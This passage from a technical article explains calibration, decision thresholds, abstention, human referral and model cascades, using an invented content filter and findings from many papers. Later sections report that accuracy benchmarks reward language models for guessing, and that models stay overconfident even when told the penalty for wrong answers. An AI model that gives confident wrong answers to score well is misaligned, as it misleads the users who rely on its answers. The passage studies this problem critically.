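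Threshold calibration closes this gap. It requires average calibration separately among the cases where a rule acts and the cases where it doesn't, for every cutoff (three days in this example) and every probability threshold. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a zero reliability gap in every two-option decision of this kind, whatever the costs. This holds because a rule's loss is a weighted sum of its two error rates, and the condition makes the forecasts of both rates correct. The guarantee applies to the average loss, not to the loss for any individual patient.

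The algorithm finds the cutoff and probability threshold with the largest error, splits the cases there, recalibrates each side, and repeats until the largest error is acceptably small. In tests that included hospital stays and estimates of household wealth from satellite images, it reduced the reliability gap more than the alternatives and led to decisions that were about as good or better.

With a yes-or-no outcome and a single threshold, it is enough to compare the average score with the actual rate on each side of the threshold. The invented filter blocks 28,800 requests a month, of which 9,000 (31.25%) are harmful, and passes 971,200, of which 1,000 (0.103%) are harmful. Its scores forecast the right loss if they average 31.25% among blocked requests and 0.103% among passed ones. If the scores for passed requests averaged half that, the forecast loss would be about 0.029 instead of 0.0388,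 a quarter too low. This error could add as little as 0.0005 to ECE, which few evaluators would notice.

### What recalibration cannot remove

In practice, requests with the same score can have different probabilities of being harmful, unlike in the examples so far. Suppose 1,000 requests score 4% and exactly 40 are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Of these requests, 200 use a coded vocabulary that the filter doesn't recognise, and 16% of those are harmful. Of the other 800, 1% are harmful. The filter passes all 1,000, at a loss of 40 × 19 = 760. Blocking the 200 and passing the rest would reduce the loss to 168 + 8 × 19 = 320. The regret is 440, or 0.44 per request, and no adjustment to the score can reduce it because all 1,000 requests have the same score.

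Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score the grouping loss. They split regret into a part that comes from miscalibration and a part that comes from grouping:

total regret = calibration regret + grouping regret

Recalibrating the scores and applying the usual threshold removes all the extra loss caused by miscalibration. This is provably the best that any rule based on the score alone can do. Moving the threshold instead works equally well if the true rate never falls as the score rises. For example, if a score of 8% corresponds to a true rate of 5%, an operator who wants to block above a true rate of 5% can block scores above 8%.

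The grouping loss doesn't determine the grouping regret exactly, since different mixtures of cases can have the same variance. If some requests had a probability of 0% and the rest 4.9%, passing them all would be correct and the regret would be zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive a lower and an upper bound from the variance, the true rate at that score and the threshold. In the example, the variance is 0.0036, the bounds are about 0.06 and 0.51, and the actual regret is 0.44. With the same variance around a true rate of 40%, far from the 5% threshold, the regret could be at most about 0.05, because few of those requests would belong on the other side. An operator looking for hidden groups should therefore start with the requests that score near the threshold.

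The researchers tested the split on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained models, 14 datasets and thresholds from 1% to 99%. They estimated each model's regret, then applied nine correction methods and measured how much the decisions improved. The estimated calibration regret accounted for 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions. ECE and three other calibration errors predicted improvement very poorly, since a badly calibrated model's scores may still fall on the right side of the threshold.

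The estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in gains beyond recalibration, while none of the standard measures (calibration errors, Brier score or AUROC) explained more than a tenth. The estimate falls short partly because it is based on bounds. The method also detects only some of the differences between cases with the same score, so it tends to understate what further training could achieve.

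Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods did and ran at least ten times faster. Retraining the model's last layer, or training a second model on its outputs and inputs, improved decisions further, but the most expensive version took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The researchers also tried recalibrating separately within different regions of the input, which took less computing time but improved decisions less. They advise estimating the two regrets before making any correction. If both are small and the expected loss is still too high, the model needs more informative inputs. The experiments covered one kind of task with two outcomes, so the exact percentages may not apply to other tasks, but the division into two regrets holds for any two-option decision.

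### Net benefit and decision curves

Regret measures the distance from the best possible decisions. An operator choosing whether to deploy a filter usually wants to compare it with having no filter. Medical researchers do this with net benefit, which counts the cases a model correctly acts on and subtracts the false alarms, converted at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = true positives / all cases − (false positives / all cases) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

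At a threshold of 5%, the exchange rate is 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. The invented filter correctly blocks 0.9% of all requests and wrongly blocks 1.98%, so its net benefit is 0.009 − 0.0198 / 19 = 0.00796. That is equivalent to catching about eight harmful requests in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Multiplying by 19, the loss from one harmful request, gives 0.151 per request, which is the reduction in expected loss from 0.19 when everything is passed to 0.0388 with the filter. On the same cases and at the same threshold, net benefit and expected loss always rank models in the same order.

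A decision curve plots a model's net benefit at each threshold, along with that of the two policies that need no model. Passing everything has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. Blocking everything has a net benefit of −0.042 at a 5% threshold, but it beats passing everything at any threshold below the base rate of 1%. A model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both.

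When two models' curves cross and the threshold is uncertain, the curves don't show which model to choose. Analysts seldom average net benefit over a range of thresholds, partly because the result has no clear meaning. Scoring rules provide an average with a clear meaning.

### When the costs are uncertain

The Brier score's squared errors are decision losses in disguise. Let a false positive cost c and a false negative 1 − c, so that the threshold is c, and give every value of c from 0 to 1 equal weight. A harmful request with score s gets through whenever c is above s, and its average loss over all values of c is (1 − s)² / 2. The filter blocks a legitimate request whenever c is no higher than s, for an average loss of s² / 2. These are half the squared errors, so

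Brier score = 2 × expected loss averaged over all cost ratios

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this result to work from the 1960s. Their formula omits the factor of 2, which does not change how models rank. Log loss is a similar average that gives extra weight to extreme cost ratios.

Weighting every cost ratio equally is a strange assumption for most decisions. For a content filter, it puts half the weight on thresholds above 50%, where wrongly blocking a request would be worse than passing a harmful one. Flores and colleagues discuss a 2017 critique by Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, who rejected the Brier score for clinical use on these grounds and preferred net benefit at specific thresholds. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but favor averaging over only the plausible range of thresholds.

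Suppose the filter's operator thinks a harmful pass is between 9 and 49 times as bad as a wrongful block. The threshold then lies between a = 2% and b = 10%. The operator clips each score to that range, replacing anything below 2% with 2% and anything above 10% with 10%, and calculates

average expected loss = [average of (outcome − clipped score)² − average of (outcome − clipped outcome)²] / (2 × (b − a))

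The second average removes the score a perfect model would get. A legitimate request with a score of 40% contributes (0.10² − 0.02²) / 0.16 = 0.06. One with a score of 90% contributes the same amount, because the filter would block both at every plausible threshold.

The range of thresholds over which loss is averaged can reverse a ranking of models. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, and Flores and colleagues cite thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four risk models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold built in. That model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but its average loss over the disputed thresholds alone was about 18% lower than theirs. Moderate changes to the range did not alter the order.

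Few researchers evaluate models in either way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper scoring rule. When the scores are calibrated, AUROC is also an average over cost ratios, but the weights come from the model's own scores, so two models may be judged on different mixtures of costs. AUROC is better suited to allocating a fixed number of places, such as intensive-care beds, where only the order of the patients matters.

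When the cost ratio is known but the base rate is uncertain, evaluators can average net benefit over a range of base rates. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* does this with the cost ratio fixed, after correcting the scores for each base rate. It weights the base rates evenly in log odds, so for a disease affecting between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 people, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. The result is a clipped version of log loss, still in units of correctly treated patients, which evaluators can separate into losses from miscalibration and poor discrimination.

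The paper's example uses predictions of death in intensive care. At any given death rate, the model's decisions were less accurate for African American patients than for white patients, even though its AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients. Its scores for African American patients were so badly miscalibrated that this outweighed the better discrimination. Reporting AUROC and a separate calibration error side by side would not have shown which effect was larger. The public data contained too few African American patients to establish that the pattern holds more widely, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the model.

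### One summary score or cost-specific measures

Developers have good reasons to prefer a single score that covers every cost ratio. They often have to choose a model before they know who will use it, and those users may have very different cost ratios. Such a score also guards against later changes. The breast cancer model that did best at thresholds between 1.66% and 3% got rapidly worse at higher ones, so a clinic that picked it for that range would regret the choice if guidelines raised the threshold. A single score also guards against abuse, since a vendor that can choose the threshold for a comparison can choose the one that makes its product look best.

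Raeth and Ludwig (2025) point out in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* that each proper scoring rule corresponds to some set of decision costs, so an evaluator who picks a standard score has picked those costs too. To test how much this matters, they compared the European forecasting centre's conventional physics-based weather model with a machine-learning model called ArchesWeatherGen over the year 2021. Each model produced 50 alternative forecasts at a time for up to 15 days ahead. From these forecasts, they calculated which action had the lowest expected cost, and then what that action cost once the weather was known.

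The two models scored almost the same on a standard proper score for temperature at 15 days, but they led to different costs for a grower deciding whether to protect plants from frost. With the machine-learning model, costs were up to 15% lower for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones. For heat warnings 10 days ahead, it cut costs by up to 9% at the highest temperature thresholds. The differences were small for wind farms deciding how much power to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because those decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds, much as the standard score does.

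The researchers couldn't find published cost functions for these decisions and wrote plausible ones themselves, so the percentages are not estimates of real savings. They also checked each model against a different record of the weather. Their other measure, the gap between expected and actual cost, is harder to interpret because they calculated it separately for each forecast. Even a perfect 10% forecast has such a gap, since the event either happens or doesn't. The reversal between hardy and sensitive plants is still good evidence that one score can't be used to choose a model for every user, because it appeared within a single task, with the same forecasts and observations.

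The case for cost-specific measures is therefore stronger for a particular deployment. An operator that knows its costs should compare models by expected loss or net benefit at its own threshold, and one that knows them only roughly should average the chosen measure over the plausible range of costs. The Brier score is a reasonable default for a developer that doesn't know who its users will be, but even that developer can publish expected loss at every threshold so that each user can look up the value at its own.

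## When to abstain or refer a case to a person

The invented filter has so far had two options, to pass a request or to block it. Many operators have a third, which is to abstain and refer the request to a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs 0.3, in the same units as the losses of 1 for a wrongful block and 19 for a harmful pass, and the reviewer is always right. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 19p from passing it, 1 − p from blocking it and 0.3 from referring it. The filter should take the option with the lowest:

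- pass if 19p < 0.3, so when p is below about 1.6%
- block if 1 − p < 0.3, so when p is above 70%
- refer everything in between

The old threshold of 5% now falls inside the referral range. The expected loss from the filter's own decision is highest there, at 0.95, so a review that cost more than 0.95 would never be worthwhile.

This is an instance of Chow's rule, which is to abstain whenever even the best decision has a higher expected loss than abstaining. C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed how the error rate depends on the share of cases rejected. As with a single threshold, scores only have to fall on the right side of each limit (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). But if the scores are wrong near a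 limit, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes using a separate threshold for each class. An operator with doubtful scores can do something similar by trying pairs of limits on labelled cases and keeping the pair with the lowest total loss.

The benefit of referral depends on how many requests fall between the limits. The table divides the filter's million monthly requests into four invented groups that match its earlier error rates.

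| True share harmful | Requests | Harmful | Loss without review | Loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 951,200 | 400 | 7,600 (pass) | 7,600 (pass) |
| 3% | 20,000 | 600 | 11,400 (pass) | 6,000 (refer) |
| 8.7% | 20,800 | 1,800 | 19,000 (block) | 6,240 (refer) |
| 90% | 8,000 | 7,200 | 800 (block) | 800 (block) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 38,800 | 20,640 |

Referring about 4% of requests cuts the expected loss per request from 0.0388 to 0.0206. It also requires 40,800 reviews a month, which take 680 hours at a minute each.

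### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

If the reviewer misses a share m of harmful requests and wrongly blocks a share f of legitimate ones, the expected loss of referring a request becomes

0.3 + p × m × 19 + (1 − p) × f

With m = 5% and f = 2%, the filter should pass requests whose probability of harm is below 1.8% and block those above 35%. The lower limit barely changes because few requests near it are harmful, so the reviewer has little to miss. The upper limit halves because the reviewer would let through some harmful requests that the filter could have blocked.

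Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of positive cases they catch, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. If recall fell the same way among the filter's reviewers and they still wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate requests, the referral range would shrink from 2.2%–13% to 2.5%–9.1%. The expected loss per request would rise from 0.0314 to 0.0369, almost the same as with no reviewers.

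Limited reviewer time has a similar effect. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that when experts have limited capacity, the loss from referring a case depends on how busy they are. Suppose the reviewers can handle only 20,800 requests a month. A review reduces expected loss by 0.61 for a request with an 8.7% chance of being harmful and by 0.27 for one with a 3% chance, so the first group should have priority. The operator can do this by raising the loss assigned to each review in the formula until the number of referrals fits the reviewers' capacity. When that loss is 0.6, the filter passes requests with less than a 3.2% chance of being harmful, blocks those above 40%, and refers the rest.

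If 20% of referred requests get no review in time and the service passes them automatically, the upper limit for referral drops from 70% to 16%, while the lower limit stays at 1.6%. If the service blocks them instead, the lower limit rises to 2.3% and the upper limit stays at 70%. A better fallback is to apply the original 5% threshold to any request not reviewed in time.

### Selective error and answer rate

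A selective predictor is a system that abstains on some cases. Researchers describe it by its answer rate, the share of cases it decides itself, and its selective error, the share of those decisions that are wrong. When some errors are more harmful than others, the average loss on answered cases can replace the selective error.

The model from the earlier calibration example gave 500 answers 90% confidence, 300 answers 60% and 200 answers 20%. If it answers only at 90% confidence, its answer rate is 50% and its selective error is 20%. Adding the 60% group raises these to 80% and 27.5%, and answering everything raises them to 100% and 36%. A plot of selective error against answer rate for every confidence threshold rises from left to right if the scores are informative and stays flat if they are not.

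The area under this curve, AURC, is the selective error averaged over all answer rates. It is about 0.24 for this model, compared with 0.36 if the model abstained at random. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Such an error counts at nearly every answer rate, and at low answer rates it is divided by only a few answers. In a test of 1,000 answers, an error with the highest confidence adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the ranking. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the errors by all cases instead of only the answered ones, which reduces that ratio to 2. Using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of six datasets.

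Models with different answer rates are hard to compare. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only its most confident 5%. A fair test of that ability sets both models to the same answer rate.

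An operator that has to deploy one of the two as they stand should compare expected losses:

expected loss = answer rate × selective error × loss from an error + (1 − answer rate) × loss from abstaining

By this formula the second model is better unless an error is more than about 9.4 times as bad as an abstention.

Some operators can't assign a loss to abstaining, for example because errors harm patients and referrals take up doctors' time. They can instead set a maximum selective error and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum answer rate and make the selective error as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as a fixed loss for abstaining, differing only in the cutoff. The system abstains when the expected loss of its best decision is above the cutoff, and chooses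 at random for cases exactly at the cutoff if necessary.

### Choosing a threshold with a limit on the error

A threshold that meets an error limit on the calibration set may not meet it in use, because the observed error could be low by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a standard remedy. The operator chooses an error limit, a tolerated chance of exceeding it (here 5% for each), and a short list of candidate thresholds, then counts the answers and errors on the calibration set at each candidate. From these counts, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound on each candidate's true selective error. Among the candidates whose bound is within the limit, the operator keeps the one with the highest answer rate.

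Testing several candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the procedure divides the tolerated chance of failure among them. With five candidates, each gets 1% and needs a 99% bound. The table shows an invented calibration set of 2,000 cases.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
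| 80% | 1,200 | 36 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 70% | 1,500 | 60 | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 1,700 | 102 | 6.0% | 7.5% |

The operator should set the threshold at 80%, which lets the system answer 60% of cases. Over repeated calibration samples, this procedure picks a threshold whose true selective error exceeds 5% at most 5% of the time. If no candidate threshold qualifies, the system can't meet the limit with these scores and this much data.

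The guarantee holds only if the operator fixes the candidates before looking at the calibration labels. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode doesn't match their theorem. It tries every observed score and leaves out the correction for multiple candidates, so anyone who copies it loses the proven guarantee. The candidates can include different scoring methods as well as thresholds, as in *ShiftGuard* (2026), provided the correction counts every combination.

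Other corrections can allow a higher answer rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds the threshold by binary search, so with 2,000 cases it examines at most 11 candidates. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, which allows the full 5% for each test. In the example, if this method started from the strictest threshold, it would accept the 70% threshold, where the 95% bound is 4.9%, and answer 75% of cases. But if the strictest threshold had only 40 answers, all correct, its bound would be 7.2% and the search would stop at the first test. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports the opposite failure when there are many groups. A tiny group may have no errors by luck, and the method can then exceed its limit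 without warning.

These bounds also assume that calibration cases are independent. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) used an average of 4.74 answers per problem and found a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem. 1,200 such answers are equivalent to about 450 independent ones by the usual formula for clustered samples. The bound at the 80% threshold would then rise from 4.4% to about 5.5%, and the threshold would no longer qualify. Conformal methods can also set thresholds, with somewhat different guarantees.

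### Better scores or better answers

An operator that wants a higher answer rate within the same error limit can look for a better confidence score. One option is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the length-adjusted probability of the chosen answer as the main baseline.

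On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that require reasoning and knowledge, three models improved greatly. When Qwen2.5-7B answered half the questions, its error rate on those answers fell from 36% to 12%. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it fell only from 39% to 35%. Two other models' scores got worse on TruthfulQA, and TinyLlama's "True" probability was usually higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones. A model that gives a misconception as its answer may well rate it as true when asked to check, but the two benchmarks Phalod used differ in too many ways to establish that as the cause.

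The length-adjusted baseline also makes self-verification look better than it is, because on ARC-Challenge that baseline was hardly better than chance at ranking Qwen2.5-7B's answers. A second baseline, the total probability without the length adjustment, needs no extra call to the model. At the same 50% answer rate, it gave a selective error of 15% on ARC-Challenge and 26% on TruthfulQA. An operator should therefore try the total probability first and use self-verification only if it does better on the operator's own task.

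Developers can also train a model to abstain. One method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether such a model is better at choosing what to withhold or just better at answering. At a given answer rate, the number of errors that remain is

errors left = errors before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

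Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it abstains on 30, including 24 of those 40. It makes 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects a net five answers, 11 errors remain, or 16%, even though the model is no better at abstaining.

Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on. A threshold on the original model's token probabilities reached only 59.5%, but a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers, reached 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

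Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy, then applied a threshold to the output of a small predictor that takes the model's activations as input. At matched answer rates, this method's average selective error was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than that of two other abstention-training methods. The advantage over TruthRL came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and on the other two the error was 0.3 points higher. The stronger argument for a separate threshold is that an operator can adjust it without retraining the model. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its answer rate by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

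### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A system can also refer cases to a more expensive model instead of a person. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a small model answers first and escalates the cases it is unsure about. In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) built a cascade for a photo-management service, where models with 4 and 12 billion parameters extracted details such as camera and lens from search queries. The larger model cost 3.02 times as much per query. Kotte used isotonic regression to turn the small model's token probabilities into a probability of error, and escalated queries when that probability exceeded a threshold. The paper reports that the cascade cost 31% less than using only the large model, while F1 (an accuracy measure that penalises both missed and spurious details) fell from 0.932 to 0.91.

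The true saving is smaller than reported because Kotte's formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has already processed it to produce the score. The reported average cost of 2.08 implies that the cascade escalated about 53% of queries. Counting both models raises the average cost to about 2.6 and lowers the saving to about 13%. The same correction lowers the uncalibrated entropy threshold's saving from about 24% to 2%, so calibration still made a difference.

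A system avoids most of the computation wasted on discarded first answers if the small model decides whether to escalate before it answers. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this for mathematics problems. Accuracy was 60% when a model with 1.7 billion parameters worked alone, 73% when it could escalate problems to a large model, and 86% when the large model answered everything. Escalating the same number of problems at random gave 65%.

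Escalating a case to a larger model helps only when the large model is right and the small one is wrong. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) adds that escalation does harm when the reverse is true. Suppose the small model is wrong on 40 of 100 escalated cases, and the large model is wrong on 30 of those 40 and on 4 others. Escalation then corrects 10 answers and spoils 4, for a net gain of 6 correct answers. It is worthwhile only if 6 times the loss from an error exceeds the price of 100 calls to the large model. Estimating the small model's errors more accurately isn't enough to decide which cases to escalate, because the cases where the small model is most likely to be wrong may also be hard for the large one.

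*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than choosing a single model, across five benchmarks. In simulations, adding more models helped on four of the five, but the gains disappeared when the confidence scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found something similar for a cheap grading model backed by a large one, where the best cascade on one dataset sent 98.5% of comparisons to Gemini 3.1 Pro and only equalled it.

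When errors are expensive, skipping the small model can be better. In Zellinger's thesis *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (2026), sending every query straight to the large model beat the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10, as long as delays cost little. Zellinger also tested referring hard questions to a human expert, treating a long chain of reasoning as the sign of difficulty. Abstaining on those questions raised accuracy to over 99% for Qwen3 235B-A22B and 97% for DeepSeek R1, but gave no improvement for OpenAI's o3, so a signal that works for one model may not work for another.

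### Confident errors and uneven groups

Abstention removes errors only where the model's confidence is low. In the earlier example, a fifth of the answers with 90% confidence are wrong, and no threshold can get the selective error below 20%. The filter has the same weakness. Requests in coded vocabulary scored 4% but had a 16% chance of being harmful, so Chow's rule would now refer them. If they scored 0.5%, however, the filter would pass all of them without review, at an expected loss of 3.04 each.

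A low average error rate can also hide a group with a high one. Suppose a system answers 950 cases from a large group with a 2% error rate and 50 from a small group with a 40% error rate. It makes 39 errors in 1,000 answers, which is within a 5% limit.

Abstaining more often may widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined five datasets where models rely on misleading cues. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lungs from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The model then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need a diagnosis. On a set of sentence pairs, answering half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On photos of celebrities,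 the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because its most confident answers for that group were wrong more often than its less confident ones.

Separate limits for each group address this, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a group with a high error rate will get fewer answers under the same limit. Each group also needs enough calibration data, at least 59 answered cases for a 95% bound below 5%. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) recommends checking each group's answer rate alongside its selective error, since the error may be low only because the model abstained on most of the group's cases.

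Jones and colleagues had more success by training the model itself to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires group labels, which developers often don't have.

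## How language models behave when errors have stated costs

In the filter example, an operator sets the threshold and applies it to the model's scores. In many products, the language model itself decides whether to answer or abstain, or whether to act or ask a person. Its choices imply a ratio between the loss from an error and the loss from abstaining, even if nobody chose that ratio. Researchers can tell the model how large the loss from an error is and check whether its behaviour changes as much as it should.

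### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it should guess however unsure it is. Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) × L

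This is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The formula is the one for the filter's decision threshold, where L is the loss from a wrong answer and 1 is the loss from withholding a right one.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it was more accurate but made almost four times as many errors. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. The researchers then told both models that only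 right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that models that have had only their initial training on text will make errors on isolated facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain on those questions, but abstaining never raises its score on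 an accuracy benchmark and sometimes lowers it.

### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested four models on SimpleQA with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The prompts expressed each penalty as partial credit for abstaining, which gives the same confidence threshold for answering. For a penalty of 3, a right answer earned 1, abstaining 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives the equivalent scores of 1, 0 and −3.

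The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. When the stated penalty was 0, it picked the better answer instead. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
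| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy. The safeguard lowered it for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that prevents many errors. With open rubrics, the safeguard raised the score at all four penalties. The table doesn't rank the models fairly, because the researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs.

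Stating a penalty of 1 also helped without the safeguard, most of all for Grok 4. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But they didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question.

A negative score has a precise meaning. If a model gets a share a of its answers right, then

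average score = answer rate × (a − (1 − a) × L)

which is negative only when a is below t. Even when the prompt called for at least a 90% chance of being right, fewer than 90% of the answers that each model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. A model that judged its chances correctly but ignored the threshold could get the same score, so telling the two apart takes a different experiment.

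### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmarking firm's test of factual knowledge. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

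The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. This differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind the newer Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

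The published figures are enough to estimate how two of the October models did per 100 questions and how they would score with larger penalties.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 54 | 45 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is about 69%, although only about a quarter of its full answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if the loss from a wrong answer is more than about half the gain from a right one. The comparison at larger penalties assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the prompt stated the penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, describes its index as matching a model's expected usefulness in real use, but that can be true only for users who lose as much from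 a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

The hallucination rate is harder to use in a deployment decision. A model that declines everything has a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but was outside the top two on net score, which implies it got fewer than half the questions right. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered one of the ten questions in the third column, its rate would rise from 22/32 (69%) to 22/31 (71%). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5% in the firm's overall index, so the extra right answer would slightly lower the model's total.

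Models have still become much better at declining to answer. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on that first version. The current version has different questions, but that alone probably doesn't explain a fall from 88% to 11% or less across Google's models.

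### Products that never saw the scoring rule

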